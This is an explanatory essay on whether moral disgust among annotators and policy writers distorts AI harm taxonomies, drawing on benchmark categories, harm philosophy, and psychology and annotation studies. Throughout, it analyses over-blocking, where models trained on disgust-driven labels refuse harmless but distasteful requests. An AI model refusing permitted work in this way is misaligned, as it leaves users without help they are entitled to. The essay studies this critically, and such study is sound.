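# How annotators' and policy writers' moral disgust enters AI harm taxonomies

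## What is a harm taxonomy, and what does it mean to say that disgust distorts one?

A harm taxonomy is a list of defined categories of content or behaviour that an AI system is meant to avoid. Developers of chatbots, image generators and content filters use these lists because the word "harmful" alone is too vague to train or test a model with. Policy writers draft the categories and the accompanying instructions. Annotators, whom some studies call raters, then label individual prompts, answers or images as harmful or not. Language models increasingly do this labelling too.

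A label of "harmful" should mean that the content could damage someone, but it might also mean that the person who applied it found the content revolting. The hypothesis that disgust distorts harm taxonomies is that revulsion influences these labels often enough, and its influence lasts far enough into development, to change what AI systems will and won't do.

### What the lists contain, and who makes them

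*AILuminate* (2025), a public benchmark of chatbot safety from the nonprofit MLCommons, has a fairly typical list of twelve harm categories. Under "nonviolent crimes", a chatbot's answer may describe a fraud but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. The same test applies under "sex-related crimes", which covers trafficking, sexual assault and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Under "sexual content", however, an answer fails if it contains pornography or engages the user in erotic chat, regardless of the consequences. MLCommons lets anyone who adopts the standard turn this category off, and concedes that generating sexual content "may be a desired feature that poses no hazard".

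Other lists are longer. The default policy in *SingGuard* (2026), a filter for text and images, has 8 broad dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 specific risk types. Operators can narrow or extend it to suit a product or region.

MLCommons uses "hazard" to mean a potential source of harm, and states that its taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". A bomb recipe that nobody follows has hurt no one, but it still belongs on a list of hazards. The fact that a listed item usually hurts nobody therefore doesn't show that disgust put it there. A better test is whether anyone can describe a plausible way for the content to lead to harm.

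Policy writers are a mixed group. The MLCommons working group was open to anyone, consisted mainly of researchers and engineers, and decided by consensus. OpenAI reports in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that dozens of people have contributed text to its published rules for model behaviour, and that staff from safety, policy, legal, communications and other teams weigh in. The company describes what counts as "helpful and safe" as the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making". It also lists keeping its "license to operate" among the goals behind the rules. That goal gives it a reason unrelated to disgust for writing restrictive rules, so a lawyer who isn't disgusted by erotica may still advise against offering it.

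Annotators vary even more. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) recruited 637 people through an online platform to judge AI-generated images. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) gave annotators a harm taxonomy and had them rate each prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The two middle grades, both "uncertain", leave the most room for personal judgement. *BabelSafe* (2026) used five language models as its main annotators and kept an item only when at least four agreed; human annotators who checked a sample agreed with the resulting labels 81.6% of the time on average. A language model in this role is called a model judge. "Overseer" is a convenient word for anyone, human or machine, whose judgement decides what a model learns to do or refuse.

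The MLCommons guidance tells annotators to apply the policy "regardless of personal views and beliefs". Whether annotators can do that when the content disgusts them is an empirical question.

### From a written rule to a refusal

A judgement of harm enters an AI system in stages. Policy writers set the rule, and annotators apply it to label thousands of examples. Developers use the labels to train a model, either directly or through a reward, a score that training pushes the model to raise. They may also train a guardrail classifier, a separate model that screens prompts or answers against the taxonomy. The user sees the result as a refusal or a blocked message. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) notes that annotations feed the training data, the reward and the tests, so slanted labels could affect both a model and the tests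 used to evaluate it. Labels are also reused in later projects. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail classifier, takes human safety labels unchanged from a 2024 data set and uses GPT-4.1 to sort the unsafe items into 14 harm categories. Distaste can enter this process in at least two places, through the policy writer's rule or the annotator's label. It can also drop out before it affects the user. In the documentation for its moderation tool, OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and not as an automatic decision to block.

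### Harm, offence and distaste

Harm is a setback to the interests of an identifiable person or group, caused in a way that can be stated. The core of this definition comes from *Harm and Self-Interest*, by the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. He holds that harming a person means invading one of their interests, and that a person has an interest in whatever they stand to gain or lose by. Strong feeling does not create an interest. In Feinberg's example, a football fan who has placed no bet may badly want the team to win, but a defeat would disappoint the fan without harming them.

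The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* compares this definition with one of its rivals, Joseph Raz's proposal that to harm people is to reduce their prospects. Raz's proposal doesn't easily explain why a brief pain is harmful. The article also points out that if a person's interests include dignity or good character, whether or not the person cares about them, then "harm" covers much of what it was supposed to exclude. Some disputes over disgust will turn out to be about whether interests include such things.

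Offence is an unpleasant state, such as shock, embarrassment or disgust, that people can feel when they encounter something. According to Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense Notes for April 5*, Feinberg would let the law act against serious offence, with penalties on the scale of a parking ticket.

Distaste is an aversion to content that does not depend on believing the content makes anyone worse off. Unlike offence, it does not require exposure, since people can object to a story merely because it exists. This difference matters in annotation because an annotator sees the content as part of a job, while the user who asked for it wanted to see it. The annotator's offence, though real, is therefore a poor guide to how the user will feel.

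Moral disgust is disgust felt as a judgement that an act or person is wrong, not just unpleasant. Psychologists distinguish it from core disgust, the recoil from rot and infection, though *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity* describes the two as closely intertwined. Researchers often study moral disgust through Purity, the concern with avoiding bodily or spiritual degradation. Moral Foundations questionnaires, a standard survey of moral concerns, measure Purity separately from Care, the concern with not harming others.

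A parochial norm is one that a community holds firmly and that others reject or have never heard of. Around 1960 the British judge Patrick Devlin could appeal to a "general abhorrence of homosexuality" in his country as a fact relevant to lawmaking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts (though Devlin did not think private, consensual gay sex should be a crime). Such norms can get written into rules. Nussbaum (2004), in *Hiding from humanity*, observes that obscenity law has typically relied on the disgust of an average member of society, applying the community's current standards. Disgust and parochialism can come apart, however. Nearly everyone recoils from cannibalism, and plenty of local taboos, such as those on mocking a monarch, have little to do with disgust. (Psychologists also use "moral parochialism" for something else, the tendency to condemn nearby wrongs more than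 distant ones, which is the subject of *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*.)

Four cases keep these ideas apart.

| Case | Does it set back someone's interests? | Does it disgust people? | Nearest category in *AILuminate* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message that tricks a pensioner into sending money | Yes | Hardly | Nonviolent crimes |
| A sexual image of a real person, made without consent | Yes | Yes | Sex-related crimes |
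| A story about unusual but consensual sex between adults | No evident victim | Some people | Sexual content, if it is explicit |
| A question about tomorrow's weather | No | No | None |

The non-consensual image is the hard case because it is both harmful and disgusting. An annotator who labels it harmful out of revulsion alone, without considering the person depicted, still gives the right label, and nobody can tell the motive from the label. A data set full of such images would make disgust look like an excellent detector of harm. The fraud message and the story are more informative because each involves harm or disgust, but not both.

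### Three claims

The charge of distortion bundles together three claims, and each could be true while another is false:

1. Disgust raises ratings of harm. People who feel disgust at some content rate it as more harmful than they otherwise would, with the likely consequences held fixed.
2. The raised ratings survive. They reach the written policies, or the labels and through them the behaviour of models.
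3. The result is an error. The system ends up restricting what there is no good reason to restrict, or neglecting what it should have caught.

The best evidence that disgust raises ratings would come from pairs of items with the same consequences, where only one is disgusting. A gap in their harm ratings would support the claim, and a careful measurement that found no gap would weaken it. Most studies of annotators offer weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues analysed 5,372 comments that annotators left on AI-generated images, and found that comments in the language of Purity went with higher harm ratings (a regression coefficient of 0.85), about as strongly as comments expressing Care (0.79) or a concern for equality (0.76). That fits the claim, but it would also fit if annotators saw a real harm and happened to describe it in Purity terms. Annotators also commented on only about one rating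 in six, and the word "disgust" came up 13 times, compared with 233 mentions of fear. Laboratory results are mixed as well. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, disgust left ratings of immorality unchanged but raised the punishment people recommended for Purity violations. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* argues that any strong negative emotion may have the same effect.

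To show that a judgement based on disgust survives, someone has to trace its effects downstream. It would be strong evidence if two models differed only in whose labels they learned from, and the one trained by more easily disgusted annotators refused more harmless but distasteful requests. *GLiGuard* reuses old labels, which shows only that disgust could be passed on this way, since nothing in the paper identifies which labels, if any, began as disgust. However, developers usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which removes one person's squeamishness but not squeamishness that most of the annotators share. Wang and colleagues found slightly less agreement where comments invoked Purity, which suggests that voting would dilute some of the effect, though they found the same for Care. Oesterling and colleagues note that annotators also disagree because they misunderstood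 the task or because the policy is ambiguous, and a majority vote hides which of these happened. For written policies, a documented legal or commercial reason for a rule is evidence against disgust as its source, though a rule can have more than one source.

Calling the result an error requires a standard for what deserves restriction, as well as data. John Stuart Mill held that only harm to others justifies coercion. By that standard, blocking the story about consenting adults is a mistake unless someone can say who it would harm and how. Feinberg would also count serious offence. Legal moralists hold that an act's wrongness is itself a reason to restrict it, even if it has no victim, though other considerations can outweigh that reason. The bioethicist Leon Kass, whom Nussbaum criticises, went further and spoke of a "wisdom of repugnance", the idea that disgust may pick up something that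 argument has missed. If researchers look hard for damage from a disgusting category and find none, the case for error gets stronger under Mill's standard. Finding damage that nobody had articulated would give Kass's view some support. These philosophers were arguing about criminal law, though, and their conclusions apply only partly to chatbots, because declining to write a story is much milder than sending someone to prison.

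### Errors in both directions

The obvious failure is over-blocking, or stopping content that harms no one. Disgust could also cause under-blocking, or letting harmful content through. If annotators label content "harmful" because it revolts them, they will not apply the label to a polite, well-written fraud message. Wang and colleagues saw something like this in their annotators' comments, where nudity tended to outweigh stereotypes and violence. They attribute this to nudity being easier to identify than stereotypes, which are a matter of degree, rather than to disgust.

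Gaps in a taxonomy need the same caution as its excesses. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) reviewed 174 categories in 17 safety taxonomies and child-safety benchmarks and found none for a child who tells a chatbot that someone is hurting them. This is a serious omission. A lack of disgust doesn't explain it, because few things disgust people more than child abuse, which appears repeatedly in these lists as content a model must not produce or help with. Egal and Taskin attribute the gap to how the field defines harm, since 104 of the 144 categories they could code reliably describe the model's output.

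*AILuminate* covers fraud, defamation, copyright infringement and leaked bank details, which few people find disgusting. These categories also fit badly with the crudest version of the charge, that taxonomies list what is revolting and omit what is merely damaging. If disgust does distort such lists, it probably affects how broadly policy writers define the sexual and graphic categories, and which way annotators lean in borderline cases.

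## What does disgust do to people's judgements of harm?

The claim that disgust raises ratings of harm draws on psychological research that long predates chatbots. Most of these studies asked people whether an act was wrong or deserved punishment, and only some also asked whether it hurt anyone. They are therefore indirect evidence about annotation, since an annotator may find a story wrong and still report that it harms nobody.

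### Offensive stories without a victim

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, interviewed 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, prosperous Porto Alegre and poorer Recife. Half the participants in each city came from a high social class and half from a low one, and the high-class adults were university students. Interviewers read them stories about people doing offensive things in private. In one, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. In others, a son breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, and a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. Only adults heard the story of a man who has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks it and eats it.

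The interviewers asked whether the act hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, whether someone should stop or punish the person who did it, and whether such a custom would be acceptable in another country. Participants who wanted to interfere and thought the custom wrong everywhere were treating the act as a moral violation rather than as bad taste.

| Adults (average over the five stories) | Named a victim or possible victim | Would be bothered to see it | Would stop or punish the person |
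|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low class | 40% | 61% | 63% |
| Recife, high class | 41% | 50% | 35% |
| Porto Alegre, low class | 51% | 63% | 57% |
| Porto Alegre, high class | 35% | 44% | 34% |
| Philadelphia, low class | 34% | 73% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, high class | 28% | 65% | 19% |

The groups differed greatly in how often they wanted to interfere, but not significantly in how often they saw a victim. The class gap remained when Haidt and colleagues kept only the answers in which a participant said that the act hurt nobody and that it would bother them. In Philadelphia, support for interference in those cases averaged 78% in the low-class group and 16% among the students.

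In the groups that tended to moralise, whether an act bothered people matched their judgement of it as a foreign custom in 70% of cases, while whether they saw a victim matched that judgement in only 56%. In the permissive groups, who were mostly students, seeing a victim was the better predictor (66% against 55%). So disgust did not lead everyone to condemn the acts. The stories bothered students in Philadelphia slightly more often than low-class adults in Recife, but the students wanted to interfere less than a third as often. They seem to have noticed the feeling and set it aside, as annotators are expected to do when they follow a labelling guide.

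Haidt later wrote that people varied much more by class within each country than they did between Brazil and the United States. However, the class groups differed in more than class. All the high-class participants in Philadelphia were white and all the low-class ones were Black, and the researchers recruited adults differently in each city. The flag and promise stories are more about disrespect than disgust, and each bothered only about two adults in five. The kissing story was a stronger test. Philadelphia's Board of Education refused to let the researchers read it to children in its public schools.

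### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

Haidt next tested whether people keep a moral judgement when their reasons for it are rebutted. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) told 31 students at the University of Virginia several such stories. In the best known, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once on holiday in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. When students objected, an interviewer played devil's advocate and answered their worries about birth defects or emotional damage by pointing back to the story. The share of students who approved rose from 20% at the start to 32% at the end. Many of the others finished by saying that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew that it was. Moral dumbfounding means keeping a moral judgement, with some puzzlement, after running out of reasons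 for it.

Haidt's explanation was that people judge from a flash of revulsion and reason afterwards to defend the verdict. If so, proving to an annotator that a story has no victim might not change the label. But the evidence for this famous result was thin. *Moral dumbfounding* was a 29-page departmental report, and *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis, noted that the report was still the only direct evidence for the effect.

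Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons all along but stopped voicing them because the interviewer kept ruling them out. They first asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The undergraduates found it believable that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the pair and those close to them (20).

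The researchers then repeated the devil's advocate interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. The interviewer told 19 of these that no harm had occurred or would occur. None changed their verdict, and 13 now chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by the original standard. Yet when asked directly, all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 conceded that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured to, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

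In a third study, Royzman and colleagues interviewed the four students out of 53 who condemned the act while believing both that it was harmless and that harmless acts are not wrong. One changed her verdict, another gave up the principle, and a third said he had only been reporting society's norm, which left one student dumbfounded. Disgust at the story predicted disapproval on its own, but not once the researchers accounted for whether students believed the relationship would be unharmed.

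These samples were small and consisted entirely of undergraduates, but the results considerably weaken the idea that people commonly condemn an act without being able to give a reason. They are less informative about where the belief in harm came from. In the third study, the students judged the act four weeks before anyone asked what they believed, so some may have concluded that it was harmful because they had already judged it wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility, and reply that a sincere belief in harm is still a reason. That answers the charge of dumbfounding, but the question for a harm taxonomy is where the belief came from.

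### Seeing a victim in whatever seems wrong

The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray propose in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2017) that people recognise wrongdoing by comparing an act with a mental template in which an intentional agent harms a vulnerable "patient". They argue that people also apply the template in reverse, perceiving someone who suffers once they have judged an act wrong. Schein and Gray call this a "dyadic loop", in which perceived harm and perceived immorality increase each other.

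Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tested the reverse process in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014). Across five studies, people perceived victims in acts that had no obvious one, and considering such acts brought harm and suffering to mind. The researchers concluded that people see these victims intuitively rather than inventing them afterwards as an excuse. Their lab gives an anecdotal example in *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. After the researchers made their case in a newspaper, a Southern Baptist preacher wrote to thank them for recognising that his congregation opposed gay marriage because it believed gay marriage was harmful.

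If the theory is right, telling annotators to put their personal views aside and label only harm, much as the MLCommons guidance does, will not fix distorted labels. An annotator who reads a story about adult siblings having consensual sex might feel disgusted, judge the siblings' conduct wrong, and as a result come to see them as damaged. The annotator would then label the story harmful in good faith, believing that the label is about harm and unaware of having broken the rule.

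The 1993 interviews give some reason to think that an instruction would help. Participants often condemned an act while saying that it hurt nobody, so their answers about harm could differ from their moral judgements. But the adults named a victim or possible victim in 38% of cases, even though the researchers had tried to write stories without any. They mentioned guilt, illness, the dead mother's spirit, "the country" and sometimes the flag itself.

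Perceived victims are sometimes real. The students who doubted the story of Julie and Mark knew that incest tends to damage real families. An annotator who labels a piece of fiction harmful may be relying on the same knowledge, but it doesn't establish that the fiction is harmful. Julie and Mark are characters, so the relevant harm is any that a chatbot's writing about them might do to real people.

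In *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, the psychologists Pizarro and Tannenbaum praise the theory's simplicity but doubt that a template of one agent and one patient can explain everything researchers have found about moral judgement.

### How much of this does disgust cause?

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, distinguish three ways disgust and condemnation could be linked. Judging an act wrong may produce disgust, disgust may make an existing condemnation harsher, or disgust alone may make a neutral act seem wrong. They find accumulating but imperfect evidence that judgement produces disgust. In one experiment, people who had just read about a moral violation were more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving". An annotator's disgust could therefore result from deciding that something is harmful, and it might not be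 disgust at all. Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, describes an unresolved debate over whether wrongdoing triggers physical disgust or whether people merely use the word for it.

To test whether disgust makes moral judgements harsher, experimenters disgust participants with something unrelated to the act they will judge, such as a foul smell, a filthy desk, or a film scene in which a drug addict searches a revolting toilet. Landy and Goodwin combined 50 such experiments and found that disgust made moral judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in judgements. The average effect was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. Correcting for the tendency of positive results to get published reduced the estimate to −0.01, which is effectively zero.

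Even 0.11 may be too high, because part of the measured effect could be moral disapproval carried over from the set-up. Someone who watches the toilet scene may disapprove of the addict, and someone who has to work at a filthy desk may resent the experimenter. The effect also varied with how disgust was induced, averaging 0.37 for tastes and smells, 0.13 for images and other visual methods, and 0.04 for reading about or imagining something disgusting. Annotators work with text and images, so the two lower figures are the relevant ones. The evidence that disgust makes neutral acts seem wrong is even weaker. Across 13 studies the average effect was 0.21, and the unpublished studies among them showed no significant effect.

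One of the most striking taste experiments has failed to replicate. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave 57 people a bitter, sweet or neutral drink and asked them to make moral judgements about six short stories. Those who had the bitter drink judged much more harshly. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment*, repeated the procedure in many laboratories. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists the outcome as "failed", with every laboratory's confidence interval including zero and some effects going in the opposite direction.

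This is good evidence about spillover, and it suggests that a revolting image probably has little effect on how an annotator judges the unrelated item that comes next. The evidence is much weaker on how disgust at an item affects the judgement of that same item, because the annotator may reasonably treat that disgust as information about it.

Disgust at the content is harder to study, because making a story more disgusting usually means changing what happens in it. The available evidence is mostly correlational and suggests that perceived harm influences moral judgements more than disgust does. Landy and Goodwin describe an experiment in which people considered dilemmas where somebody could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. Participants' beliefs about which choice would cause the least harm predicted their verdicts better than their feelings of disgust and sympathy did. In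 another study, people judged a dinner guest who spat into a napkin. Whether they thought this had affected anyone badly mattered more to their judgements than how disgusting they found it.

These results, like the third study of Julie and Mark, have a weakness if Gray and Schein are right that disgust leads people to perceive harm, which then leads them to condemn. In that case, a statistical model that controls for perceived harm will make disgust look unimportant, because it removes the effect that disgust has through perceived harm. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing harm ratings for matched pairs in which only one item is disgusting.

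Some people are also more easily disgusted than others. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between this lasting sensitivity and the severity of moral judgements. The association is modest, since the two share only about 5% of their variation, but it is far larger than the experiments found for a passing feeling of disgust. It does not show that sensitivity causes severity, because political conservatism goes with both, as Landy and Goodwin point out. People who judge more severely may also pay more attention to things like uncollected dog mess, and so be disgusted more often.

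*Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, by Landy and Piazza, offers another explanation. In four studies, sensitivity to many other feelings also predicted moral judgements, and sensitivity to disgust also predicted judgements that had nothing to do with morality. An easily disgusted annotator may just give extreme ratings in general. If the same annotator rates a fraud message as severely as a disgusting one, squeamishness is a poor explanation.

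### Is Purity a separate moral concern?

The 1993 interviews partly tested ideas from the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who had proposed that cultures draw on three moral codes. The first concerns harm, rights and justice, the second concerns duty and hierarchy, and the third, "divinity", condemns acts that pollute or degrade a person even if they hurt nobody else. The participants rarely appealed to divinity to explain their answers, except in the case of the chicken. Even so, the idea that morality extends beyond harm became central to Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt later developed with colleagues.

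According to this theory, evolution has prepared people to moralise at least five kinds of concern as they grow up: Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Purity. Niemi, Hartshorne and colleagues (2020) note that most people agree on the importance of preventing deliberate harm and unfairness but differ widely over the other, "binding" values. Two annotators could therefore agree about fraud and disagree about erotica without either of them being careless. (Whether annotators' Purity scores predict their labels is a separate, empirical matter.)

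Gray's lab argues that Purity is not a separate moral concern, and that people condemn impure acts because they perceive harm in them. According to SPSP, the lab has tested the two theories against each other by examining whether people judge harm differently from other moral concerns, whether they see "harmless" taboos as harmless, and whether liberals are blind to loyalty and purity. The lab reports that the results favour a single template based on harm.

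In another article from SPSP, defenders of Moral Foundations Theory accuse Gray and his colleagues of a "bait-and-switch". They say the lab relies on a weak version of the harm hypothesis, in which harm can be personal, institutional or even spiritual. With a definition that broad, someone could probably describe any immoral act as harmful. The positions are also closer than they appear, since Schein and Gray accept that people hold a variety of values and that perceptions of harm are flexible. Niemi and colleagues say it is unclear how to reconcile the two theories.

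In this dispute, the breadth of the definition of harm matters most for harm taxonomies. If harm means a setback to someone's interests, spiritual degradation will seldom qualify. Under both theories, an annotator who perceives such degradation may still use the label "harmful". But Moral Foundations Theory predicts that some annotators, if asked who was hurt, would answer "nobody" and stand by their objection, while Gray and Schein's theory predicts that most would name a victim.

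Purity and disgust are also less closely connected than their names imply. Landy and Goodwin found that induced disgust had almost the same effect on judgements of Purity violations (0.10) as on judgements of other violations (0.11), whereas the effect should be largest for Purity violations if disgust were the special emotion of Purity. Landy and Piazza attribute to some theorists the narrower view that disgust matters only when an act involves things that are disgusting anyway, such as gore or certain kinds of sex. Even on this view, disgust would matter for much of the sexual and graphic material in a harm taxonomy.

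### Concept creep

Harm categories can also broaden without disgust. The psychologist Nick Haslam argued in *Concept Creep* (2016) that psychology's harm-related concepts had been expanding for decades, "horizontally" to new kinds of case and "vertically" to milder ones. His examples were abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. Bullying originally meant repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one, but it came to include conduct at work and online, with looser requirements about repetition and intent. Haslam connected the trend with a growing sensitivity to harm. He did not regard it as simply a mistake, because a wider concept can draw attention to suffering that people had ignored.

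Disgust should broaden a taxonomy's categories for sex, gore and bodily functions, whereas concept creep should broaden those for harassment, bias and emotional distress, which few people find physically revolting. Recent history suggests that the two are at least partly independent. While the concepts Haslam studied were expanding, people in many Western countries became more tolerant of homosexuality and other consensual sex that they had once found disgusting.

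Annotators' idea of harm might also widen over a much shorter period. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some of the purple ones blue. Much the same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. An annotator who seldom sees anything dangerous may start to label milder material harmful, whether or not any of it is disgusting.

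The two processes could reinforce each other. If "trauma" expands to include distress at reading something upsetting, an annotator's revulsion at a text counts as evidence that the text is harmful, and what the annotator would once have called offence now fits the definition of harm.

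## Do annotators' backgrounds and moral values change what they label harmful?

Researchers who study annotators usually record the annotators' backgrounds and values, then check whether these predict their labels. They do, although weakly in most studies. It is much harder to tell whether disgust affects the labels.

If disgust, and not just general strictness, influences labels, annotators who care a lot about Purity should rate sexual and gory material as more harmful than their colleagues do, but rate fraud about the same. Only a question about harm can show annotators mistaking distaste for harm, because an annotator asked how "offensive" something is can report distaste alone and still answer correctly.

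### Comments on AI-generated images

Wang and colleagues had their 637 annotators judge 1,000 AI-generated images, each alongside its prompt. The prompts came from Adversarial Nibbler, a collection of attempts to get unsafe pictures out of image generators. Each annotator saw about 50 images and rated each one twice on a five-point scale, first for how "harmful or offensive" they found it and then for how much so they thought other people would find it. They could then tick reasons, such as violence, explicit sex or stereotypes, and add a comment.

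Unlike MLCommons, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to refer to their "unique values" and personal experiences, so an annotator who found a nude image offensive but harmless was following the instructions by giving it a high score. The study is therefore good evidence of what bothers annotators, but not of whether they confuse distaste with harm.

Its finding about Purity also depends on the language model GPT-4o, which labeled the moral concerns in each comment and found at least one in 24.4% of the comments. The researchers tested GPT-4o on 5,000 Reddit posts that trained people had already coded. The human coders agreed with only 31% of its Purity labels, and it missed 80% of the posts they had labeled Purity. Its F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.24 for Purity and 0.54 for Care.

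Random errors in GPT-4o's labels would usually make a real relationship look weaker, so the link between Purity comments and harm ratings could be stronger than the reported coefficient. Systematic errors are more worrying. One annotator remarked that an image contained "some nudity" and favoured one ethnicity, and GPT-4o marked the comment as both Purity and Equality. But people can mention nudity without being disgusted by it. If GPT-4o marked many comments like that one, the coefficient mostly shows that annotators who noticed nudity gave higher scores, as the list of reasons encouraged them to do. The prompt words that best predicted a Purity comment included "nudity", "naked", "sexual" and "religious".

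The tally of emotion words, by contrast, probably understates disgust. Wang and colleagues treat "disturbing" as a word for fear, but annotators also used it to describe "torn flesh and missing limbs". Others wrote "eww", "yuk" or "vile" without using the word "disgust". The researchers also classed a comment beginning "This is disgusting" as anger, because the annotator was complaining about how an image had sexualised a secretary. Mentions of fear would probably still outnumber mentions of disgust in a recount, since fear led by a wide margin and nearly half of its mentions concerned violent images.

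Annotators reacted very differently to visual glitches in generated images, such as twisted faces or misplaced limbs. One wrote that an image was not harmful because the man "just has a bit of a distorted face". Another took a distorted face to be "indicative of pain", and others called deformed clown faces "gross looking". A badly drawn face doesn't set back anyone's interests, so if it raises a harm rating, the cause is the annotator's unease or a mistaken belief that the picture shows an injury. The annotator who saw pain in a rendering error perceived a victim where there was none, roughly as Schein and Gray's theory predicts. Wang and colleagues don't report how often glitches raised ratings, and they expect the problem to shrink as image generators improve.

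Their impression that nudity outweighed stereotypes and violence also came from reading comments, and the tick-box counts don't always support it. A picture of a secretary sitting on a table got 19 ticks for sexual content and 18 for stereotypes, so in that case at least, noticing the sexual content did not stop annotators from noticing the stereotype.

About 79% of annotators rated other people's likely reactions as stronger, on average, than their own. This suggests that taboos can enter labels even when the annotator feels no disgust. An annotator who has no objection to an image may still mark it as harmful because they expect other people to object, much as one of the students in the study by Royzman and colleagues condemned Julie and Mark only to report society's norm.

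### How much depends on the prompt, and how much on the person

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked only about harm. They had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children across borders), imagining that a chatbot gave a helpful and accurate answer. A language model wrote the prompts in graded series, from innocent to plainly dangerous, and the researchers chose mostly from the middle of the range, where people disagree. One prompt that divided participants was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

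Features of the prompts, such as the type of action and its likely effects, explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. The participants' traits explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the statistical model allowed traits to combine. Prompts about harm to children, self-harm and crime got higher ratings than prompts about psychological or social harm. Overall, participants seem to have judged mainly the content of the prompts and given most weight to direct and physical dangers.

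The comparison somewhat overstates how much the prompts matter relative to the participants, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from benign to dangerous but accepted participants first-come, first-served. The traits they measured also capture only part of how people differ. When they replaced their list of prompt features with a much richer numerical summary of each prompt's wording, they still explained only 39.1% of the variation. Much of the rest probably comes from differences between people that the questionnaires missed, or from people being inconsistent.

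Differences in how strongly certain people reacted to certain content are more relevant to disgust. Li and colleagues condensed 21 psychological measures into three broad factors, one of which contrasts authority and power with universalism and benevolence (concern for other people's welfare). Participants nearer the authority end gave relatively higher ratings to prompts with sexual content (coefficient 0.036) and relatively lower ratings to prompts about harm to children (−0.033) or justice and fairness (−0.021).

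These coefficients are tiny. Li and colleagues measured everything in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). If a participant is one standard deviation towards the authority end and a prompt is one standard deviation above average in sexual content, the coefficient of 0.036 means that the combination adds 0.036 standard deviations to the rating. A standard deviation can't exceed 50 points on a 100-point scale, so this adds less than two points. If the participant and the prompt are both two standard deviations from average, it adds at most about seven. That could move a borderline prompt over a threshold, but it would not make an innocent question look dangerous.

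Some of the smaller results may also be due to chance. Thirteen traits and more than 60 prompt features allow about 800 pairings, and the paper lists 21 of them as statistically significant. Nine of these, including the results for sexual content and harm to children, are less likely to be flukes, because each would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

Even if the result for sexual content is real, it does not correspond well to Purity. Purity scores belong mainly to a different factor, which contrasts tradition and purity with hedonism and excitement, and that factor has no significant interaction with sexual content. Its only listed interaction is with economic harm (−0.021), where more traditional participants appear to have given slightly less weight to harms such as fraud. This would fit the idea that people preoccupied with Purity under-rate harms that aren't disgusting,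 but the effect is too small to be strong evidence. Participants who considered religion important rated sexual content slightly higher (0.020), but the category covers non-consensual as well as explicit material, so a higher rating could reflect concern for a victim.

The study may also be a weak test of disgust because participants only read a short request and imagined the reply. An annotator who has to read a long, graphic story or look at a picture might react more strongly.

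### Offensive comments in 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, collected ratings from 4,309 participants in 21 countries. Each participant rated the offensiveness of 40 English-language comments, nearly all from social media, on a five-point scale where 0 means not offensive at all, and then completed a Moral Foundations questionnaire. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13). They were lowest in Oceania and in a group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80).

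Half the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive language", which mentioned profanity, vulgarity and the aim of insulting someone. The definition reduced the differences between regions but did not remove them. The F statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation inside them, was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it. Written instructions can therefore make annotators' labels more alike, but people still interpret the instructions by their own standards.

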